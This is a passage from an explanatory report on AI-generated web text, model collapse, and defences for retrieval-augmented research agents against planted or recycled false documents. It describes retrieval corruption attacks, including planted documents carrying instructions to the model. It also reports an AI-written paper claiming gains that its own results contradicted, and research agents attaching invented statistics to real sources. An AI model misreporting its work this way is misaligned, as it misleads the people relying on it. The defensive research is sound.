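which is the same as before. What the offices have lost is a way of noticing their mistakes. Someone who phoned ten independent offices would hear at least one disagreement about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and could then look into it. Ten offices that follow the same system always agree, including when they are all wrong.

Real offices would fall somewhere in between, because staff have local knowledge and don't always do what the system recommends. If ρ is the correlation between any two offices' errors, the standard deviation for *n* offices with error rate *p* is

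√(n p (1 − p) (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If the offices' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of offices that get a question wrong rises from 7 to about 69. It would then be fairly common for 150 offices to get the same question wrong, which would practically never happen if their errors were independent.

The 5% is also an average over ordinary questions. A lamp manufacturer trying to mislead the offices would care about only one question, and would need to get a false answer into only one system instead of fooling 1,000 offices separately.

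### How much of the web AI has written

If the city publishes the agent's report, the report will join much other AI-written text online. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use for training data. The share was near zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

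A detector's raw count can't give this figure, because detectors flag some human text and miss some AI text. To measure the false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, when very little web text came from AI. To measure the misses, they used collections of text already known to be AI-generated. In simplified form, if θ is the true share of AI pages, then

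share flagged = θ × (share of AI pages caught) + (1 − θ) × (false-alarm rate)

and rearranging gives

θ = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of AI pages caught − false-alarm rate)

Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, falsely flagged 4.5% of the older English-only pages and caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in tests. If it flagged 27% of current English pages, the true share would be (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 33%, close to their estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages. Their full model makes this correction separately for pages of different languages, lengths and kinds of website, and accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

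The interval is still probably too narrow. The second detector was barely better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on the first. For languages other than English, the first detector identified only 36% of AI text in the one test collection available, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that no test covered. The false-alarm rate also varied widely and reached 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language.

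Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, got a much lower number from the same archive with the same family of detector. They found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. They didn't correct for the detector's errors, but that explains little of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, so its false-alarm rate was low. If it caught 72.5% of AI pages, the correction would raise 10% only to about 13%. For the corrected figure to reach 33%, the detector would need to have missed more than 70% of AI pages.

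The two teams probably used different thresholds for AI editing. Bestvater and colleagues looked for pages that AI had written or substantially edited, whereas Visokay and colleagues counted AI-edited text more broadly. So AI seems to have had some part in a tenth to a third of English-language pages in mid-2026, depending on how much editing counts.

AI-generated text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, because many older pages predate ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used samples from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

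| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | More than a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, mid-2025 | About 35% |

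The fourth row covers only pages with a publication date in their code. According to the Pew Research Center, where Bestvater works, these make up only 10% to 15% of pages and are not a random selection.

Dolezal and colleagues also estimated the rate of false statements in each monthly sample and compared it with the amount of AI text. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant, although most of the US adults they surveyed believed that AI text was exposing them to more falsehoods. With fewer than three years of monthly samples, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result counts against the idea that the web is filling up with AI-written errors. The evidence for reduced variety was clearer, as AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were.

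The AI text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-linked sites linked to them. AI had written or edited text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the highest. The figure was about 6% for US government and university sites (.gov and .edu). This matters most in data voids, where agents have to rely on obscure sites.

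### Model collapse

Some of these pages will become training data. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention in 2024. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) recounts their finding that the rare parts of the original data disappear over successive rounds of training.

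A very simple model shows why. Suppose an engineer measures the brightness of M = 100 street lamps and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the readings. She throws the readings away, draws 100 artificial ones from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the standard measure of spread, is

v̂ = (1/M) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the same 100 readings. That average sits closer to the readings than the true average does, because she calculated it from them. The estimate therefore comes out slightly too small, with an expected value of

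E(v̂) = (1 − 1/M) × v

where v is the variance of the curve that produced the readings. The next round starts from the smaller variance and shrinks it again. After *n* rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ times the original, and for 100 rounds that is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

On average, about 37% of the original variance is left, although nobody has altered a reading. A few runs that happen to keep a wide spread pull this average up, and a typical run would keep only about 13%.

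Suresh and colleagues use the standard correction for this bias, dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the average variance over many runs constant. In any single run, though, the variance still goes to zero eventually, because random errors build up and no original data is left to correct them.

The good news is that this takes a long time when the samples are large. With a million readings per round, 100 rounds would leave 99.99% of the expected variance. Suresh and colleagues proved something similar for words. If a word appears λ times in the original text, the probability that it survives *k* rounds is at least

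1 − exp(−λ/k)

Over 100 rounds, a word that appeared 1,000 times is almost certain to survive, but one that appeared ten times is guaranteed only about a 10% chance. These figures come from toy models of language, in which a word's survival doesn't depend on whether the statement it belongs to is true. By analogy, a rumour on thousands of pages could outlast a correction that appeared on ten.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

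Developers can keep a copy of the web from 2021 and add new data to it instead of replacing it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared these two approaches. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got worse with every round. When the researchers kept the original stories and added the new ones, later models did as well as the first or better.

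They found the same pattern with models that generate molecular structures, and a weaker version with images of faces. In the image test, keeping the original data greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for a simple case, fitting a linear equation to noisy data. The error after 100 rounds, as a multiple of the error after the first, is roughly:

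- **New data replaces old:** every round adds the same amount of error, so the total is 100.
- **Only synthetic data, but more of it each round:** round *i* adds 1/*i*, for a total of about 5.2, and the total keeps growing without limit.
- **All data kept, including the original:** round *i* adds at most 1/*i*², for a total of at most 1.63. However many rounds follow, it can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64.

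Whether the last result counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit, and here the error has a limit of 1.64. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error significantly larger than a model would have if trained on the same amount of natural data. After 100 rounds, the model that kept everything has 100 times as much data as it started with. If all of that data had been real, its error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of the original, so by this definition the model has collapsed badly. Much of the dispute seems to come from this difference in definitions, and both sides can be right about the mathematics.

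Later work has qualified the reassuring result. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier findings that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted even when the training data mixed real and synthetic examples. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the field as showing that accumulating data can behave very differently from replacing it, but that accumulation too prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

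The proportion of fresh data also matters. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model stayed stable when 90% of the data in each round was new and real. Given the estimates above, a developer can't assume that the web meets that standard, although training sets also contain books, older archives and other material.

Most of these results concern a model trained on the output of its own earlier versions. A new model that learns from web text is also trained on the output of competing models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies that case, but Dolezal and colleagues still call it an open question whether a mixture of different models would degrade in the same way.

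Total collapse of commercial models looks unlikely as long as their developers keep old data and people keep writing. A partial loss of accuracy would be harder to notice. *SynthSentry* (2026) points to a gap between fluency and factual accuracy in language models trained on AI-generated text, so a model can still write fluently after it starts getting facts wrong.

### One source that looks like several

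False output can return to AI systems through training, and much sooner through web search. Allaham and Diakopoulos could read 19,154 of the sources that the four AI search tools cited, and Pangram classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. These pages made up about 28% of Copilot's sources, 15% of Gemini's, 9% of Perplexity's and 7% of ChatGPT's.

The true figure may be higher. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among the cited sources and didn't wrongly flag any others, the real share would be about 23%. They didn't check whether the cited pages were accurate, so it's unknown how much of the AI-generated text was false.

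The city's report could spread the same way. Another city's agent finds it on an official website and cites it for the 30% figure. A consultant then cites both cities, and a trade magazine reports the consultant's findings. An agent searching a year later finds four documents from four respectable organisations, all repeating the same claim about accidents from a false page that may no longer exist. Nobody who repeated the claim intended to deceive anyone. Bixonimania spread similarly from a hoax preprint into a medical journal.

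Asking a second AI tool may not reveal the problem. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, fewer than 4% of the web addresses cited by four tools appeared in more than one tool's list. An official who consulted two tools would therefore see mostly different sources, but those sources could still have taken their facts from the same place.

Somebody can also create such a chain on purpose. According to a 2025 report by Graphika, a company that investigates influence campaigns, affiliates of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN registered websites that looked like independent outlets. They used AI to translate CGTN's articles into local languages and did not say where the articles came from. People have long passed propaganda through third parties, but they used to need writers and translators.

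AI rewriting also removes the shared wording and mistakes that can reveal copying. Ten AI-written versions of one newsletter story can have different wording, examples and headlines, so an agent that compares the texts may count them as ten separate reports.

This kind of deliberate recycling is almost the reverse of model collapse. Somebody picks one rare claim and makes it look common, whereas collapse needs no adversary and removes whatever is rare, true or false. Keeping the original data helps against collapse but may do nothing against deliberate recycling. A 2021 archive of the web preserves a lot of human writing, but it contains nothing about whether Russian troops captured Volnoye in July 2026.

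## Technical defences: tracing, comparing and verifying sources

AI rewriting can hide that several articles share one source, so an AI system can't rely on their wording alone. It can also check where each document came from, whether the documents agree, and whether the claim itself is true. Each check has different drawbacks and can fail in a different way.

Researchers have tested only a few of these defences against an adversary who knows how the defence works. A defence can stop ready-made falsehoods and still let through one designed to get past it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, note that stronger attacks have overturned the claims made for many earlier defences in AI security.

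### Signed records of origin

A digital signature can show who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to photographs, videos and other files. The publisher's software calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes. It adds details such as the date and the editing software, then signs the record with a secret key. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone who alters the file can't forge the publisher's signature without the secret key, even if they know how the system works.

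However, a signature doesn't show that the contents are true. If a lamp manufacturer signs a brochure claiming that LED lighting cuts night-time accidents by 30%, the signature will be valid whether or not the claim is true. Russia's defence ministry could likewise have signed its false announcement about Volnoye.

Signatures do make it harder to falsely attribute a paper to a prestigious institution, a tactic that made Zhu and colleagues' research agents more likely to adopt a false conclusion. If an institution signed all its papers, an agent would have good reason to doubt an unsigned paper that carried its name.

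The main limitation of signed records is that most web pages don't have them, and websites often strip them from images that users upload. An agent that accepted only signed documents would therefore reject most of the true information on the web.

The same method works for datasets. If Philadelphia's police department signed each version of its data on traffic stops, an agent could check in seconds whether the hash of a downloaded copy matches the official one. The copies to which Gyevnár and colleagues added invented stops would not match, and the department's list of versions would show no update after 2018. But a copy in which another researcher had only corrected a spelling mistake would not match either, so a mismatch justifies a closer look but doesn't prove fraud. The check can't help if someone published an invented dataset under a new name or falsified the records before the department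 signed them.

Retraction notices are also part of a paper's record, and agents need to be able to look them up. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, distributes a database of retractions. Checking it takes little effort and should rarely reject sound work, but it misses any fraud that no journal has acted on yet, as with bixonimania.

### Answering from each document separately

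When a model reads ten documents together, one false document can change how it interprets the other nine. Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, prevents this by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of having a model answer from retrieved documents.)

For a yes-or-no question, combining the answers can be a simple vote. Suppose the official's agent retrieves ten documents about whether new lamps reduced accidents in a certain town. Seven support yes, two support no, and one doesn't say. An adversary may replace any two of the ten. The most damaging choice is to replace two documents that support yes with two that support no, which gives

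- yes: 7 − 2 = 5
- no: 2 + 2 = 4

so yes still wins. If the vote had been 6 to 2, with two documents not saying, the same attack would have produced a 4 to 4 tie.

Each replacement can take a vote from one side and give it to the other, so it changes the lead by at most 2. If *a* documents support the leading answer and *b* support its rival, the answer is certain to survive *k* replacements when

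a − b > 2k

With two replacements, the lead must be more than 4, so 7 to 2 is enough but 6 to 2 isn't. Xiang and colleagues express the same condition using only the documents that the adversary hasn't touched, where the lead must be more than *k*. In the first example, those documents split 5 to 2, and the lead of 3 is enough because *k* is 2.

The official sees the vote only after any tampering, but she can work backwards from it. If she sees 7 to 2 for yes, and at most two documents are false replacements, then yes won the original vote by at least 5 to 4.

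This calculation protects whichever answer most documents support, whether or not it is true. If seven of the ten documents repeat a mistake, replacing two of them with accurate ones won't change the result. Xiang and colleagues say that a correct answer can't be guaranteed unless useful documents outnumber malicious ones, and that otherwise even a person relying only on the documents couldn't answer accurately.

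The guarantee also fails if the documents share an origin. Suppose five of the seven documents supporting "yes" copied one trade newsletter. An adversary who gets a false story into the newsletter changes all five, and a vote of 7 to 2 becomes 2 to 7. An agent that knew about the copying would count the newsletter once and start from a vote of 3 to 2, which a single replacement would reverse. So *k* has to be the number of separate origins an adversary could corrupt, and AI rewriting makes that number hard to determine.

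### How much the vote protects

Longer answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and gives the model only the keywords that appear in enough answers. Another version has the model read each document separately, then adds up the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. A probability can't be more than 1, so one false document can add at most 1 to any token's total.

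Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version with the model Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent events, using ten Google results for each. When they added one document containing false text, the model answered 16% of the questions correctly without the defence and 72% with it. When there was no attack, it answered 69% correctly without the defence and 71% with it.

They also calculated the share of answers that were certain to stay correct whatever one added document contained. This *certified accuracy* was 38%, and it holds even against an adversary who knows the defence, the model and the question. Accuracy under the most damaging possible attack is between 38% and 72%, because the attack they tried may have been weaker.

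An added document pushes the lowest-ranked result off the list. An adversary who can choose which document to replace, as in the voting example, does more damage. Certified accuracy against one such replacement was only 28%. Multiple-choice questions were easier to protect, with certified accuracy of 71% against one added document and 59% against one replaced document.

The figures may be low partly because few search results contain the correct answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) used the same 100 questions and found that, on average, only 26% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. An adversary therefore wouldn't need many false documents to match the number of correct ones.

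RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. It also lost some true information, especially in longer answers. With GPT-3.5 and no attack, accuracy on the questions about recent events fell from 65.4% to 56.4%, and the average score for short biographies fell from 76.6 to 59.4 out of 100. Letting the model read three documents at a time reduced the loss but weakened the guarantee, since one false document could then spoil the answer from its whole group.

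A more serious limitation for research agents is that Xiang and colleagues tested questions whose answers appear in a single passage. In *DRNOISE*, agents had to combine several records to find the answer. A model reading those records one at a time would probably output "I don't know" for each, so the only answer counted would come from the false article.

### Keeping the documents that agree

Shen and colleagues also begin with separate answers, but they use them to choose which documents to keep. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one whose documents rank higher in the search results. The main model answers from the full text of the chosen documents, so it loses less detail than it would with keywords.

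This worked better than RobustRAG in most of their tests. With GPT-4o-mini and one false document at the top of ten results, accuracy on the questions about recent events was 70%, compared with 67% for RobustRAG and 45% with no defence. Without an attack, accuracy was 76%, one point below the undefended system, while RobustRAG scored 71%. Scores for the biographies fell by about one point out of 100, compared with about 20 for RobustRAG. The time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with Mistral-7B.

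These scores don't measure how many true documents the system discarded, because a model can still answer correctly after losing several. Discarding them would do the most harm when only a minority of the documents are true. If nine press reports say that accidents fell and the police records contradict them, the largest consistent set leaves out the police records.

The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. If the contradiction checker never errs, the system keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. If it does err, the proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are false, that there are enough documents, and that the checker's errors are rare and independent. With eight honest documents and two false ones, the error rates are low enough if, for example, the checker reports false contradictions in fewer than about 3% of honest pairs and misses fewer than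 about 23% of real contradictions between honest and false documents. The checker that Shen and colleagues used scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure something slightly different, but the scores give little assurance that the conditions hold. In simulations with error rates of 5% and 20–40%, the method still worked when about three in ten documents were false.

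Using search rankings helps only if false pages rank low. In a test of a sampling version of the method with 50 documents, a planted document was among those finally selected for 0.8% of questions when it was at the bottom of the list and 61.4% when it was at the top. The planted documents contained instructions to the model rather than false facts. Shen and colleagues argue that reaching the top is difficult because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. Their argument is reasonable for popular questions, but not for data voids.

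They also tried one attack designed to get past the contradiction checker. It raised the 61.4% to 72.4%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the planted answer had to be compatible with the true one, which made it less misleading. This is mildly reassuring, but it was one attack on one model, and the researchers call for more.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes combining documents by drawing several small groups from the retrieved texts and merging the model's internal representations of those groups. Its default test retrieves eight texts and makes 20% of them false, which rounds down to one. Of the 56 possible groups of three, 35 (about 63%) exclude the false text. With two false texts, only 20 groups (about 36%) would exclude both, so success against one wouldn't show that the method can handle two.

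### Linking each claim to its evidence

These methods all choose between documents, but a reader of a finished report needs to know what supports each sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research agents store a graph connecting every claim to the passages and reasoning steps behind it. Each link is marked to show whether a passage supports or contradicts the claim. Ordinary logs list searches and downloads, but they don't record why the agent thought a passage supported its conclusion.

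They propose four measures of how easy a report is to audit. Suppose the official's report makes 40 claims and has 50 citations.

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way to a source. If 30 can be traced, it is 75%.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations whose source really supports the claim. If 40 do, it is 80%.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses. If the sources conflict on four points and the report mentions one, it is 25%.
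- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to check a claim. At three minutes each, the whole report takes two hours.

Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if checking its work takes much less effort than producing it. That standard is hard to meet when an agent can write a report in 20 minutes. To the objection that graphs add too much overhead, they reply that automated checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim. Looking up a stored link may be that fast, but a person or a model still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. The paper illustrates its measures with a small example rather than a trial, so it is too early to say how much time they would save.

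In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often cited sources support the claims in reports from three open-source research systems. In each system, several agents pass material to one another. Typically, one agent condenses search results, another writes notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. *Citation recall*, the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

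To find the cause of an unsupported sentence, they compared it with the material that the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had used that material correctly, they went back to the agent that supplied it, and continued until they found the error or reached an original document. They sorted the errors into four types:

- the agent wrote something that its material didn't support
- it relied on material that had no citation
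- it left out the citation
- it cited only some of the sources needed

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, and most of those were citation mistakes. About 31% of all the errors were invented content. TrajectoryKit was much worse, and its orchestrator often attached a made-up statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality, so an official who judged them by how good they looked would have missed these errors.

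Errors were much less common when an agent worked from a single document. Only 3.8% of the short extracts that AI-Q took from individual pages had problems, compared with 70.8% of sampled sentences in the notes that combined several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, which raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% in a test on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about equally well. These gains are only slightly larger than the standard errors of the averages, so they need to be confirmed in a larger test. The automatic judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

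None of this checks whether a source is true. If a fake paper says that LED lighting cuts accidents by 30%, a report that repeats the figure and cites the paper has perfect citation recall. Better citations would still help the official by showing her which paper to investigate.

### Checking with different evidence

Checking whether the 30% figure is true requires evidence that doesn't depend on the paper. Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewer agents often see the same evidence as the agent that wrote the report, so they check only whether the report is consistent with itself. The second agent in Zhu and colleagues' tests had a similar weakness.

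A reviewer with different sources should do better, although it will also reject some true claims. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims in a set of reports are false. A reviewer that catches 70% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones would remove 70 false claims and 45 true ones. As with flagged datasets, marking the claims it rejects for someone to check would be better than deleting them. The sources also have to differ in origin, not only in web address. For the lighting question, hospital admissions would be a better source than another trade magazine. Using a different company's model may also help a little.

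Recomputing a result from the raw data catches a different kind of error. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that runs experiments and writes papers about them. One of its experiments was meant to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks. The method increased the number of calculations by 23% and the running time by 18%, but the paper claimed better efficiency because accuracy had improved. The experiment's own results contradicted this claim, and independent evaluators found the error after hours of reading code and logs. Recomputing works only if the researchers share their data, and it can't reveal that the data is false.

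A new experiment avoids this problem because it produces its own data. The town could install new lamps on a randomly chosen half of its streets and count night-time accidents for a year. If each half would normally have 100 accidents and the lamps really cut them by 30%, the expected counts are 100 and 70. The difference is 30, and its standard deviation from chance alone is about

√(100 + 70) ≈ 13

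so the effect would probably be visible. In a smaller town with 10 accidents on each half, the expected difference is 3 and the standard deviation is about 4. That town would need around ten years of data to do as well as the larger one does in a year. The experiment can also fail if somebody falsifies the counts, which is a good reason not to let the lamp manufacturer collect them.

### Declining to answer

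When an agent can't get better evidence, it can decline to give an answer. The right point at which to do so depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and no answer is worth 0. If the agent is right with probability *p*, answering is worthwhile on average when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If buying the wrong lamps would do four times as much harm as buying the right ones would do good, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. The unreliable trade newsletter alone justified 60% confidence, so the agent should decline on that basis. The fall in hospital admissions raised confidence to 86%, which was enough for the agent to answer.

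This rule depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. An agent that counts copies as independent reports will be too confident and answer anyway.

Abstaining also withholds true information. If the agent's 60% estimate is accurate, for every 100 such stories it refuses to repeat, it avoids 40 false claims and withholds 60 true ones. It could get most of the benefit of both repeating the story and abstaining by telling the official that one newsletter reports a fall in accidents and that hospital admissions would be a good way to check.

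An adversary may even want the agent to decline. In the voting example, replacing two documents turned a vote of 6 to 2 into a tie. A company that profits from the old lamps may be able to delay the contract for new ones just by getting the agent to report that the evidence is inconclusive. An agent that declines should therefore say which documents disagree and where they came from.

### Comparing the defences

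A dash in the table means the studies discussed here give no figure for the defence's effect. The last column shows whether anyone has tested the defence against an adversary who knows how it works.

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost, including true information lost | Fails when | Tested against an informed adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files and datasets | — | Cheap to check; rejects unsigned or harmlessly edited material if required | The signer is wrong or lying | Designed to resist forgery, but not false content |
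| Retraction lookup | — | Cheap; loses little | No journal has retracted the paper yet | No |
| Separate answers (Xiang and colleagues) | 72% correct with one false document, 16% without the defence | 1.16 to 3.65 times slower; up to 9 points of accuracy on short questions, more on long answers | False documents outnumber useful ones, or sources share an origin | Yes, by proof, for a limited number of false documents |
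| Largest consistent set (Shen and colleagues) | 70% correct with a false document ranked first, 45% without the defence | About 3.6 times slower; about 1 point of accuracy in the same tests; discards true minority views | The top result is false, or there is no consistent majority | One small test, and a proof with stronger assumptions |
| Claim-level audit (Rasheed and colleagues) | — | Storage and reviewers' time | The source is false | No |
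| Tracing citation errors (Hirsch and colleagues) | Citation recall up about 5 points after fixes | Extra model calls; the judge is sometimes wrong | The source is false | No |
| Reviewer with different sources | — | A second investigation; rejects some true claims | The sources share an origin | No |
| Recomputing from raw data | — | Access to the data and staff time | The data is false | No |
| New experiment | — | Money and months or years | There are too few events, or someone falsifies the counts | No |
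| Declining to answer | — | Withholds true answers | The agent is overconfident, or the adversary wants doubt | No |

Using several defences together catches more falsehoods but also loses more true information. Suppose an agent applies three checks and drops any document that fails one of them. If each check lets through 40% of false documents and rejects 5% of true ones, and their errors are independent, then

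- false documents that pass all three: 0.4³ ≈ 6%
- true documents that fail at least one: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The 6% is probably too optimistic, because the same falsehood can often defeat several checks. If a signed announcement is false but nobody else has covered the subject, its signature is still valid, no document contradicts it, and the agent's report can cite it correctly. To detect the falsehood, the agent would need new evidence from a witness or from an instrument that was at the scene.

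## Who judges reliability and who controls access to good sources

A filter that drops unreliable websites needs somebody to decide which websites are unreliable, and it needs reliable ones that AI systems are allowed to read. Rating companies and governments heavily influence those decisions, and publishers control access. If the city official's agent skips a trade newsletter because of its low score, the agent is trusting whoever gave the score. If it then finds no good newspaper report on street lighting, the newspapers may have blocked it.

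### How ratings and exclusion lists work

NewsGuard, the company behind some of the chatbot audits, has journalists rate thousands of news outlets. They score each outlet out of 100 using nine published criteria, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reports that much of NewsGuard's business comes from firms that advise advertisers and from AI companies looking for information they can trust.

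A developer could leave low-rated sites out of its training data, rank them lower in search results, or have the model mention the rating to the user. The strictest option is an *exclusion list* of sites that the system never reads.

The main argument for ratings is that a rater can know things about a publisher that don't appear on the page. The newsletter that printed a lamp manufacturer's invented success stories looked no different after it became unreliable. Someone who had followed it for years might have noticed the change and warned every agent at once. Ratings also take little work to apply, because one judgement covers every article on a site.

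Excluding a site can be a crude measure, because it removes the site's true reports along with its false ones. The loss is small if other sites carry the true reports, but they may not if the subject is obscure.

The Global Disinformation Index proposes a narrower list, covering only sites attributed to known malicious state actors. Maintainers would keep the list updated, which is necessary because the Pravda network alone has more than 200 sites. In the organisation's small test on Claude, a list of 191 sites reduced the cases in which those sites appeared from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the contested claim in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, so there is no sign that the list made the answers more accurate. Perhaps unlisted sites carried the same claims. The organisation calls its proposal a partial solution, but this test does not prove that it is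 one.

Excluding a source can also remove information the reader needs. In one answer about Volnoye, Claude noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Someone who had already seen the claim on social media would learn more from that answer than from one that left the ministry out. The Global Disinformation Index accepts that a chatbot can cite a state-controlled site if it names the source and adds context. This seems a good reason to label sources rather than exclude them wherever the model reliably passes the label on.

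### The objections

Critics most often accuse reliability raters of political bias. NewsGuard gave the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump, a score of 20. A Newsmax spokesman told reporters that NewsGuard's founder had started the company to target conservative media and deprive them of advertising.

NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism*, an opinionated piece hostile to the government, repeats some scores that the *Wall Street Journal* had pointed out. The conservative *National Review* has 92.5, CNN 80, Fox News 69.5 and the left-leaning MS NOW 49.5. A simple preference for the left wouldn't produce that order. Still, these are a handful of famous outlets out of thousands, and raters could be less careful with small ones. A better test would have people of different politics independently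 apply the nine criteria to the same random sample of sites.

A wrong reliability score does more harm inside an AI system than in a web browser. Someone who pays NewsGuard $4.95 a month can see a site's score and read the site anyway. NewsGuard has this use in mind when it denies that its work involves any censorship or blocking, and for subscribers the denial is convincing. It is much less convincing if an AI developer uses the scores to exclude sites, because users can't see that anything is missing and the publisher may never find out. If the few companies whose chatbots serve hundreds of millions of people all bought the same ratings, one mistake could remove a site from most AI answers. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing lists of the sites they exclude and letting those sites appeal.

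Ratings might also hide people who are right before most experts agree with them. *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media* (Sullum, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to suppress what it considered misinformation. Jay Bhattacharya, a health economist who had criticised lockdowns and vaccine mandates, was one of the original plaintiffs and now directs the National Institutes of Health. His appointment shows how quickly official opinion can change, though not that he was right. A list that followed official opinion would have changed with it. In March 2026 the remaining plaintiffs reached a settlement, subject to a judge's approval, that would bar the surgeon general and two federal agencies from threatening companies that decline to remove protected speech. Sullum adds that the Trump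 administration tries to shape online speech too, by insisting that platforms carry content they would prefer to reject.

A list of state-run sites largely avoids this problem because it selects sites by who controls them, not by what they publish, so it wouldn't include a dissenting doctor's blog. But investigators would have to work out who controls each site, and a small publisher wrongly identified as state-run might struggle to disprove it.

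### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the argument about bias has reached the courts. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records of its ratings, methods and communications. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages and then sued the agency in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for opinions that the First Amendment protects. The FTC told reporters that NewsGuard's accusations had no basis in law or fact.

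In April 2026 the FTC and eight states settled a collusion case with three advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. In its announcement, the FTC alleged that the agencies had agreed on a common standard that put sites labelled as misinformation at risk of losing all their advertising. It also alleged that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index used the label to cut off funding for political views they disfavoured. The agencies neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to CNA's *Big ad agencies settle US FTC probe into alleged boycott*. The orders last ten years, according to Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*.

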